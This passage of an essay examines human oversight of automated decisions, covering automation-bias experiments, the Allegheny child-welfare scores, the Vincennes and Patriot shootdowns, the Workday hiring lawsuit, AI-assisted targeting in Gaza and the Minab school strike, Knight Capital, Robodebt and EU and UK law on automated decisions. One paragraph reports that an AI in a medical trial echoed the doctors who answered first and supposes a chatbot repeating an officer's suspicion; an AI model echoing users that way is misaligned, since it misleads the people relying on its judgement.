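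Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no automation bias. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants relied on the algorithm's prediction no more than on the expert's. The result held in a second experiment with 904 people and a third with 1,345 civil servants. These findings are reassuring about algorithms in particular, but they don't show that people resist bad advice, because people may defer to algorithms and experts equally.

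In the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance, whatever its source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this tendency to adopt advice that matches a stereotype "selective adherence". The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits had made them more alert to discrimination by algorithms.

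Police officers can be selective in a similar way. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) reports an experiment in which Dutch officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers could catch a faulty recommendation, but *‘Just like I thought’* points out that they would also limit a fair system's ability to correct their prejudices. In the benefits agency, selective adherence would add to any bias in the filter. If the software flags too many claims from one neighbourhood, an officer who already distrusts that neighbourhood will uphold too many of the flags, and the agency will record each one as agreement between officer and software.

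Advice from language models may be harder to resist, because it comes as fluent reasoning instead of a number. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, with advice from GPT-4o, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored about 73 per cent on diagnosis, against 85 per cent for the others. Because no group worked without advice, some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from believing bad advice. Even so, the training did not protect the doctors. People can also influence the AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, it echoed the doctors who had answered first. If an officer tells a chatbot about a suspicion before asking for its opinion, the chatbot may likewise repeat the suspicion in more polished language.

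### The screeners who had heard the call

The most encouraging evidence comes from the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County that Green mentions. Screeners on the county's hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, using a risk score from 1 to 20 that software calculates from county records. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong values into the calculation, making some scores too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what the screeners did. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

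They managed this without knowing about the fault. They had heard the caller's allegations, which the score left out, and they could look up the family's history. A screener who saw a low score for a family with a long record of serious reports had a good chance of noticing that something was wrong. The bail judges who outperformed their algorithm also seem to have used facts it didn't have.

I think this comparison explains more than any general theory about whether people trust machines. A benefits officer who sees only the file the software assembled could be as sceptical as the Allegheny screeners and still have no other information to check it against. The comparison is limited, though, because callers had already reported every one of these families, so the screeners' good judgement did not help a child whom nobody had reported.

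### What the *Vincennes* displayed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats and mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The plane was actually climbing. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the plane's altitude and civilian identification code.

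The large screens in front of the captain showed the plane's position and course but not its altitude. To tell whether the plane was climbing or descending, a crew member had to call up its altitude on a small readout and compare the number with an earlier one. In the last minutes the captain heard that it was descending. A crew member had also reported a military identification code, probably because his equipment was still receiving signals from the area around the airport the airliner had left, where it could pick up another aircraft. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

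The displays were only part of the cause. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what they read. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, judged that the plane was no threat. But the captain had only minutes, and the fact that would have contradicted his fear took the most work to see.

Better software would not have helped much on the *Vincennes*, because the software was right. In the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, which Horowitz and Kahn describe, an automated aid did make an error. The established practice was to default to the automated settings, and three people died in two incidents. An accuracy test before deployment might have caught the Patriot's fault. To catch the fault on the *Vincennes*, the Navy would have had to test the crew and the screens together, under pressure, with a climbing airliner.

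### Applicants whom no employer saw

In hiring, people harmed by a filter's mistakes have a strong motive to complain. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. He claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

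Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed in July 2024 because Workday may have acted as the employers' agent, which would allow a court to hold a supplier of filtering software liable for discrimination. A June 2026 ruling also let the claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

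The current dispute is whether applicants may sue Workday as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined an age-discrimination claim that the court provisionally allowed to proceed collectively in May 2025, and the plaintiffs also want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to refuse the classes and stop the age claim from proceeding collectively, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which draws on the court filings. A hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027.

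Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says recruiters and hiring managers choose whom to reject, and that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features. One compares a CV with the job advertisement, another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and a third finds past applicants recruiters might want to contact.

Software can make most of a decision even when a person makes the final choice. If a recruiter reads only the top 50 of 1,000 applications ranked by software, the other 950 applicants lose the job because of their place in the list, even though the software has rejected nobody. A court might look at how heavily the employer relied on the ranking, much as the EU's highest court did with German credit scores in the SCHUFA case.

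Workday's argument about evidence is harder to answer. To belong to the age group, a person must show that the AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The court has yet to rule on these arguments. But if applicants can't tell whether software ranked them, the silence they describe is equally consistent with discrimination and with its absence. Workday and the employers could tell which it was, but neither has much reason to volunteer that information, and applicants can't ask anyone to justify a ranking they don't know about.

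### Letting people see past the filter

Showing uncertainty is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. The agency could print on each file that 84 of every 100 flagged claims are honest, which would give officers a better starting point than "likely fraud". But they may stop reading the figure after a few weeks because it would be the same on every file. A separate confidence level for each claim may not help much either, since such figures made no significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. It also would not alert an officer to a document that the software never received.

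The Allegheny evidence supports giving people a source of information that does not pass through the filter. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends such sources in JSP 936 and also wants training to help users judge how far to trust a system in different conditions, including unusual cases in which they have to fall back on other ways of working. An alternative source is of little use unless it is independent. If the agency checks a flag against a second database supplied by the same data broker, both will contain the same mistakes. Telephoning the claimant would be a much better check. At ten minutes each, 500 calls a day would take more than 83 hours, the full working day of about ten more officers, so an agency that hires nobody has in effect decided not to make the calls.

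Neither remedy reaches the 9,500 claims that nobody opens, so the agency needs to sample those too. One additional officer could read 100 unflagged claims a day, chosen at random. If fraud is as rare among them as one in 475, the officer would find about 53 cases in a year of 250 working days, assuming that 4.8 minutes per claim is enough to recognise fraud. That is only about 1 per cent of the 5,000 frauds that the software misses in a year, so sampling cannot replace a better filter. But it would let the agency estimate that it misses between 15 and 25 frauds a day, which it could not do by reviewing flagged claims. Reading more of the claims that scored just below the threshold would catch more fraud for the same effort. Some of the sample should still be random, because the most worrying frauds are those to which the software gives the lowest risk scores.

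An employer could do this more easily. It could mix 20 applications from the bottom 950 with the top 50, hide the ranking, and see whom its recruiters want to interview. If they picked the same proportion of low-ranked applicants as of high-ranked ones, the ranking would be excluding people without identifying better candidates. The employer would also have to record each applicant's rank, and applicants like Mobley could then ask for that record.

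## Whether people can intervene at machine speed and volume

An officer with a second source of information still needs time to consult it. The agency's five officers had 4.8 minutes per file only if they read for eight hours without a break. Breaks, meetings and telephone calls leave each officer perhaps six hours a day for reviewing. That gives the five of them 1,800 minutes, or 3.6 minutes for each of 500 cases. If the agency uses the software to process ten times as many claims without hiring more officers, they will have about 22 seconds per case.

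Suppose a proper check takes 15 minutes, because the officer has to search another department's database and telephone the claimant. The five officers can then properly check 120 cases a day, which is 24 per cent of 500 cases but only 2.4 per cent of 5,000. These figures would be the same however conscientious the officers were. To check every case properly, the agency would need 21 officers for 500 cases a day and 209 for 5,000.

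The officers could insist on taking 15 minutes per case, but then 380 of each day's 500 cases would wait. After ten working days the queue would hold 3,800 people, most of them honest, and clearing it would take more than six weeks even if the software flagged nobody else. The officers can only choose between hurried decisions and late ones, but the manager can avoid both by hiring more people or flagging fewer claims.

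### Who sets the deadline

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent scarcity of time, which comes from the situation, from induced scarcity, which an institution creates by expecting people to keep pace with its software. A missile in flight leaves its target little time to respond, however well staffed the defences are. The benefits officers are short of time because a manager chose to have five officers handle 500 flags. The claimant's rent is due on Wednesday, but the case is urgent only because the software had already stopped the money.

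Blame depends partly on why time was short. People can fairly ask whether a crew had prepared for the little time an incoming missile leaves them. If an institution set the deadline, they can also ask why it did not allow more time. In war the causes are often mixed, because the enemy's speed limits how much time a commander can take.

### Checking a nuclear alarm

A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target. Some people want AI to interpret early-warning sensor data because it would be faster than analysts and leave a country's leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that somebody has to check the alarm, which may use up the time the AI saved.

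They give several reasons why checking the alarm would be slow. A system's accuracy in tests does not show whether this particular alarm is right. Researchers who try to fool such systems have found that the systems make mistakes no person would make, so analysts cannot assume that an error would look familiar. The software's reasoning is also often obscure, so it takes time to work out why it raised the alarm.

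Suppose the AI needs one minute to reach a conclusion that would have taken analysts eight. It has saved seven minutes, but if confirming its answer takes nine, the leaders have two minutes less than before. Skipping the check would be reckless even with a very accurate system. If the AI assessed the data once a minute and raised a false alarm only once in a million assessments, it would still raise one about every two years. No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so every alarm so far would have been false.

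AI may still save time here. Analysts could examine other sensors while the AI worked, and software that quickly explained away a harmless signal might be very useful. But the time saved has to be measured after the check, because a government that counts the AI's seven minutes as extra time to think is assuming that the alarm is real.

### Target lists in Gaza

The best-known allegation of induced scarcity concerns Israel's use of AI in Gaza. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli army reportedly used one system, the Gospel, to propose buildings to bomb and another, Lavender, to propose people to target. Most of the public detail comes from anonymous sources who spoke to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call.

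According to these reports, which Amoroso and colleagues summarise, output rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source said the work was "like a factory" and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Another said he usually spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. Lavender was reportedly wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to a militant group or none. Just Security, a legal and policy publication, notes reports that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

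The benefits officers would also have about twenty seconds per case at ten times the volume. But more time alone would not have helped if the reviewer was checking only the target's sex, because even without making a mistake he would have approved every man whom Lavender had wrongly marked.

Even with faster software, the army could have kept its old pace of review and approved fewer targets. If the reports are accurate, superiors instead rewarded staff for keeping up with the software. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice they describe would breach the duty to take precautions in attacks. A commander who knew of a 10 per cent error rate could hardly call the resulting deaths unforeseeable, even without knowing which names were wrong.

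The Israeli army denied the central claims in April 2024. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Reviewers could still have spent only 20 seconds on a name, since staff may not have followed that rule. But the two sides contradict each other on what Lavender did. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name and how many they rejected could settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published them.

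### The school in Minab

In the American campaign against Iran, the evidence of a mistake is much firmer than the evidence about AI. The United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Drone Wars UK. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that American officials said the military relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. On the first day, 28 February 2026, missiles hit the elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 people who died, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

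The school building was once part of the Iranian military base next to it. It was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, according to Defense One (2026), so the target data were at least nine years out of date.

The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but that others missed the analyst's note and the relevant computer systems did not communicate. Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon in a letter why the school stayed on the target list for years after that warning (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026).

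Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If this is right, the problem was that people with the authority to wait ignored correct warnings from the software, not that they trusted a machine too much.

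Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cites sources who blame people. It adds that reviewers who did not compare new satellite photographs with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. That may excuse a junior reviewer, though not a commander who had seen the warnings.

The attackers largely created the hurry at Minab themselves. They chose the day the war began, and the school had stood in the same place for years. A commander may have good reasons to hit a naval base on the first day, but staff could have checked the base long before anyone set a date.

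### What the inquiries established

Just Security reports that a preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target coding, and that officials said an AI-assisted system was unlikely to have caused the error. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude, which works with Maven, helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not create targets directly. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, describes a larger role for the model, saying it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. By 23 October 2026 the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and AI's role remained unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

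Defense One argues that the strike shows Maven speeding up targeting beyond people's ability to validate it. This is plausible, but the published evidence supports only the narrower claim that commanders went ahead without validating their data. Software that reduces days of planning to seconds could have given staff days for checking, and if the command instead used that time to approve more targets, that was the command's choice.

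The official inquiry has moved slowly. Cohen reports that in April the investigating officer submitted findings to US Central Command, which ran the campaign. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual final review of all the intelligence on the strike. One American official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from examining failures going back years.

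A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a firmer conclusion in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out the strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). It said that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective, and that the strike amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. American officials did not reply to the mission's requests for information. The finding does not depend on what Maven did, because the duty to verify a target is the same whether a person or a program proposed it.

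A congressional hearing the day before added little about Minab. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports witnesses' warnings that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The events at Minab are consistent with that warning, but the hearing could not establish who approved the strike or what they had seen.

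Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, ask whether programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders or their superiors are criminally responsible when AI leads people into a targeting mistake. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders who bypassed the warnings are the obvious people to question about Minab. They had information and the power to wait, so the case does not look like a responsibility gap, though public accountability has so far been missing.

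Staff may also lack time to investigate harm. Central Command has cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, according to an official quoted by The Intercept (2026). In May the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. Spending just 15 minutes on each munition would take the remaining team member about 3,400 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

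Poor records can make an investigation impossible even when there are enough staff. Asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press.

### A minute and forty-five minutes

The crews in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 seem to have had very little time. On 23 March an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as an anti-radar missile. According to the British board of inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The plane's identification equipment had probably failed. If the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

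Ten days later another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that the Patriots had faced nine enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 allied flights. Trusting the software was dangerous with so many friendly aircraft in the sky, though it might make sense under a heavy missile attack.

The armed forces answered for the shootdowns mainly as institutions. Their inquiries found fault with the classification rules, training and equipment, but nobody was court-martialled for either incident. It would have been harsh to punish the soldiers who shot down the Tornado for doing in one minute what the army had trained them to do, when the people who wrote the rules and the training had much longer to think about friendly aircraft.

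On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital introduced new trading software, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. An old program on that server, which involved no AI, began sending orders and did not stop. In the 45 minutes that staff had to respond, it made more than four million trades and Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff were present throughout. Before the market opened, the firm's system had sent some of them 97 emails mentioning an error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the losses began, staff were able to intervene but did not understand the problem. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse by setting off the old program there as well.

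The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Knight $12 million in 2013. It charged the firm but no individual, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Knight's shareholders bore much of the loss, and a rival, Getco, took over the firm that year. The SEC found that Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. If it had, the trading would probably have stopped within the first minute, before anyone understood the fault.

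### The price of being slow

Armed forces have a serious reason to want faster decisions. American officers often describe combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. The side that completes the cycle sooner forces its enemy to respond to a situation that has already changed. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a study of military autonomy by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that AI can provide this advantage. According to Lee's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," and mentioned targeting cycles in particular.

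This argument is persuasive when the target can move or shoot back. Suppose an enemy gun crew fires on a town and drives away ten minutes later. If approving a strike takes 15 minutes, the crew will escape every time and go on killing people. Careful review then also leads to deaths, which nobody will list in a report on the review.

An army's advantage in speed also depends on how fast its opponent is. If both armies halve the time they take to decide, neither gains an advantage, and both have half as long to notice a mistake. Amoroso and colleagues think fear of falling behind is already shaping the doctrine of the major military powers. A commander who slows down alone may still lose, so the lack of any relative gain is a better argument for agreed limits than for one army slowing down by itself.

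The need for speed does not justify a hasty decision to strike a building, which cannot move, and a quick decision does not ensure that a strike is worthwhile. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how, in British targeting, a lawyer advises on whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser on whether they should. A lawful strike can still divide a coalition or lose an army the cooperation of local people. No fixed rule settles whether forces should strike, so that question is easy to neglect when hundreds of targets are waiting. Summers accepts that armies cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but wants them to redesign it rather than abandon it.

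### Slowing down where it counts

Amoroso and colleagues recommend designing systems to slow people down when they make high-stakes judgements. A targeting system could block approval until the reviewer had opened a recent photograph of the site. This would achieve much more than making the reviewer wait five minutes in front of the same screen. The pause must also be hard to skip. The warnings reported before the Minab strike did not help because commanders could bypass them. If an army needs exceptions, it could require commanders to record their reasons under their own names.

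Checking targets before a war also takes less work than it may seem. If verifying a target properly takes ten hours, 1,000 targets need 10,000 hours. Fifty analysts working six hours a day could finish in about seven weeks. That is far too slow for the first night of a campaign but manageable beforehand, provided they recheck any site that may have changed.

A cap on volume is more reliable than a pause, because it works even if the reviewers do not improve. The benefits agency could limit its software to flagging 120 claims a day, the number its officers can check properly. If 16 per cent of those flags were right, as at present, the software would wrongly pause about 101 honest claims a day instead of 420. It would also catch about 19 frauds instead of 80, though it would catch more if the agency chose the 120 claims with the highest scores and those flags were right more often. Managers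 who think the missed fraud too costly can hire more officers to check more claims. Armies face a similar choice. Drone Wars UK calculates that a 1 per cent failure rate across 1,000 targets could mean ten incidents of civilian harm in a day. Capping the number of targets at 100 would reduce that to one incident at the same failure rate.

Automatic halts suit failures like Knight's, which grow faster than anyone can diagnose them. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent before the last part of the day. A halt is useful only if stopping is safer than carrying on, which is usually true of a stock market but not of a ship under missile attack. At the benefits agency, a halt would have to stop the software from pausing payments, so that people continued to be paid. In an air campaign, a credible report that a strike had hit a school could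 trigger a suspension of strikes on every other target whose data were equally old. This rule could not have saved the children in Minab, but it might have prevented a similar mistake later.

When a situation inherently leaves little time to decide, people have to set limits beforehand, as a captain does with a ship's automatic defences. Amoroso and colleagues report that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants limits on how long, where and at what scale autonomous weapons operate. A targeting command could similarly bar any strike based on information more than two years old and have the software enforce the rule. Such limits can also be wrong, as the Patriot's classification rules were, but the people who write them can test and correct them when no missile is approaching.

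Testing has to include the people who will use the system and the pace at which they will work. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) objects that current tests of AI models reveal little about their use under pressure in a military hierarchy. An army could also use the trial with planted mistakes that would suit the benefits agency, running it once at the rate it expects in war and again at half that rate. If the staff caught far more outdated targets at the slower rate, the army would have evidence for where to set its cap.

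## What is lost when software takes over a human process

Slower review helps only if people still do some of the work. When software takes over a whole process, an organisation can also lose things it never wrote down as part of anyone's job.

A caseworker who checks whether a claimant received too much benefit does more than apply a rule. She can use discretion, perhaps by giving someone in hospital another month to find a payslip. She can ask the colleague at the next desk whether a figure looks odd. She has to note why she thinks the claimant owes money, and the claimant can ring her to dispute it. After a few hundred files, she knows which local employers fill in their forms badly. Almost none of this is in the rule, so a programmer who works from the rule can easily leave it out.

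Some of what is lost may not matter much. Human discretion makes decisions less consistent, and a chat with a colleague can spread a prejudice as easily as it catches a mistake. Software applies the same rule to everybody and can record every step. But if the rule is wrong, everybody is judged by it, as hundreds of thousands of Australians were under the Robodebt scheme.

### A debt made by division

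Robodebt was the popular name for an automated system that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* points out that it was not an AI system. Its central calculation was a division, so the case shows what automation can do without machine learning.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the income figures that employers gave the tax office often covered a whole year. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how the government's system spread that income evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher, the government could claim it had overpaid the person.

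Suppose a shop worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing in the other 13. While out of work, she correctly reports no income and receives A$600 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$200. She owes nothing. But the software divides her A$26,000 for the year by 26 and treats her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, which would entitle her to only A$200. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work, or A$5,200. The government could add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing her false debt to A$5,720.

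Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work. The court said this problem should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge.

### What the compliance officers used to do

The government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Compliance officers then reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, according to a legal blog's extract from the 2023 report of the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme (*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023)). They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the mismatch, required the employer to provide details. One enquiry to the shop would have shown that the worker had left halfway through the year.

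Under Robodebt, the department treated the tax figure as sufficient unless the recipient disproved it. Recipients therefore had to do the officer's job without the officer's legal power to demand records. The department asked about work from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the first letters so that people would have to respond online.

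Many people never responded, sometimes because the department had written to an old address. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent made contact, so the planners could have expected to rely on averaging in most cases. By 27 January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those subject to it.

The officers' slowness had also limited how much damage a bad rule could do. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. At the old pace, reviewing the 866,857 possible overpayments in the first three years of data would have taken 43 years. An officer who had wrongly accused 20 people would probably have heard from several of them before accusing many more.

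The Robodebt debts would have been unlawful even without automation. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff used the same tax data to raise debts when people did not reply. Having staff involved made little difference once they had stopped making enquiries. The Royal Commission still concluded that automation, by "removing the human element", was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The policy produced false debts, which the software made numerous and hard to dispute.

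### Who decided that she owed the money

An official may never have looked at the shop worker's file. The department could say that her employer supplied the figure, she failed to correct it and the computer did the sum. All three statements would be true, but together they would make it sound as if nobody had decided anything.

But the software did what people had designed it to do, so Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines does not excuse them. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Over the next few weeks, officials prepared a Cabinet proposal that said the plan would not need new legislation. The proposal left out averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Some front-line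 and junior staff later raised concerns but were ignored, according to the Australian Public Service Commission.

The government as an institution has paid heavily for Robodebt. The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to withdraw the debts, refund the money and pay a further A$112 million. On 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation, and most recipients should be paid between October 2026 and March 2027, or from mid-2028 if they chose an individual assessment (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*). The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, while the budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.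 Money cannot repair all of the harm. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded a debt that she says he did not owe.

Individuals have faced much lighter consequences. In September 2024 the Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times. Two of them, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, had run the department responsible for the scheme. The commission could not sanction them because they had left the service. It recommended reprimands, fines or demotions for the four who still worked there, one of whom retired first.

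In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials during preparation of the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the scheme. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. According to Canberra Daily, they included former prime minister Scott Morrison. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* said it was unclear what consequences either would face beyond a damaged reputation.

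Robodebt is therefore poor evidence for a responsibility gap. Some people should have known better, and investigators eventually identified many of them. But establishing who had misled whom took more than a decade from the first legal warning and required inquiries with the power to demand documents. A claimant in 2016 with an unexplained debt and no telephone number to call could not have found this out.

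### When the law calls a decision automated

European law tries to protect people from such treatment by restricting fully automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

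Australia is outside the GDPR, but under a similar rule, a debt that software raised because nobody replied would almost certainly have counted as a solely automated decision. The government would probably have needed a law authorising such decisions, and would then have had to tell parliament about averaging, which its officials had avoided mentioning even to Cabinet.

The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, because a company can supply a score and say that its customer made the decision. SCHUFA, a credit agency, used this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case decided by the CJEU, the EU's highest court. A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

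The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The court also wanted to prevent a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have done so because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

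This is a good answer to organisations that divide a decision until no part of it seems to count. It is less clear how strongly a customer must rely on a score. A bank that refuses 99 per cent of applicants with low scores may be simply following the score, or its staff may have examined each file and agreed. The applicant would need the bank's records to find out which. At the benefits agency, careful officers would lift most of the pauses, so the software's flag would hardly amount to a decision to refuse the claim. The pause itself is different, because no officer approves it.

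In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 and treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, even if a person took part. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of software to evaluate personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. But the Act also permits many more automated decisions than Article 22 did. It keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records, while for other significant decisions it mainly requires safeguards, which include telling people about the decision and letting them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

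An agency might still prefer to say its reviewers are meaningfully involved, because these safeguards would then not apply. The Act makes that claim harder to defend when an officer has 22 seconds per case.

A European Commission proposal would loosen the EU's rule by moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups. In March 2026, a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

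### People who no longer know how

A right to human intervention does little good if nobody at the agency can still do the work. Bainbridge expected people to lose their skills at tasks they had handed over to machines, and a study of Polish doctors suggests that this loss can begin within months.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) examines four centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. It compares examinations that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4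 per cent) afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

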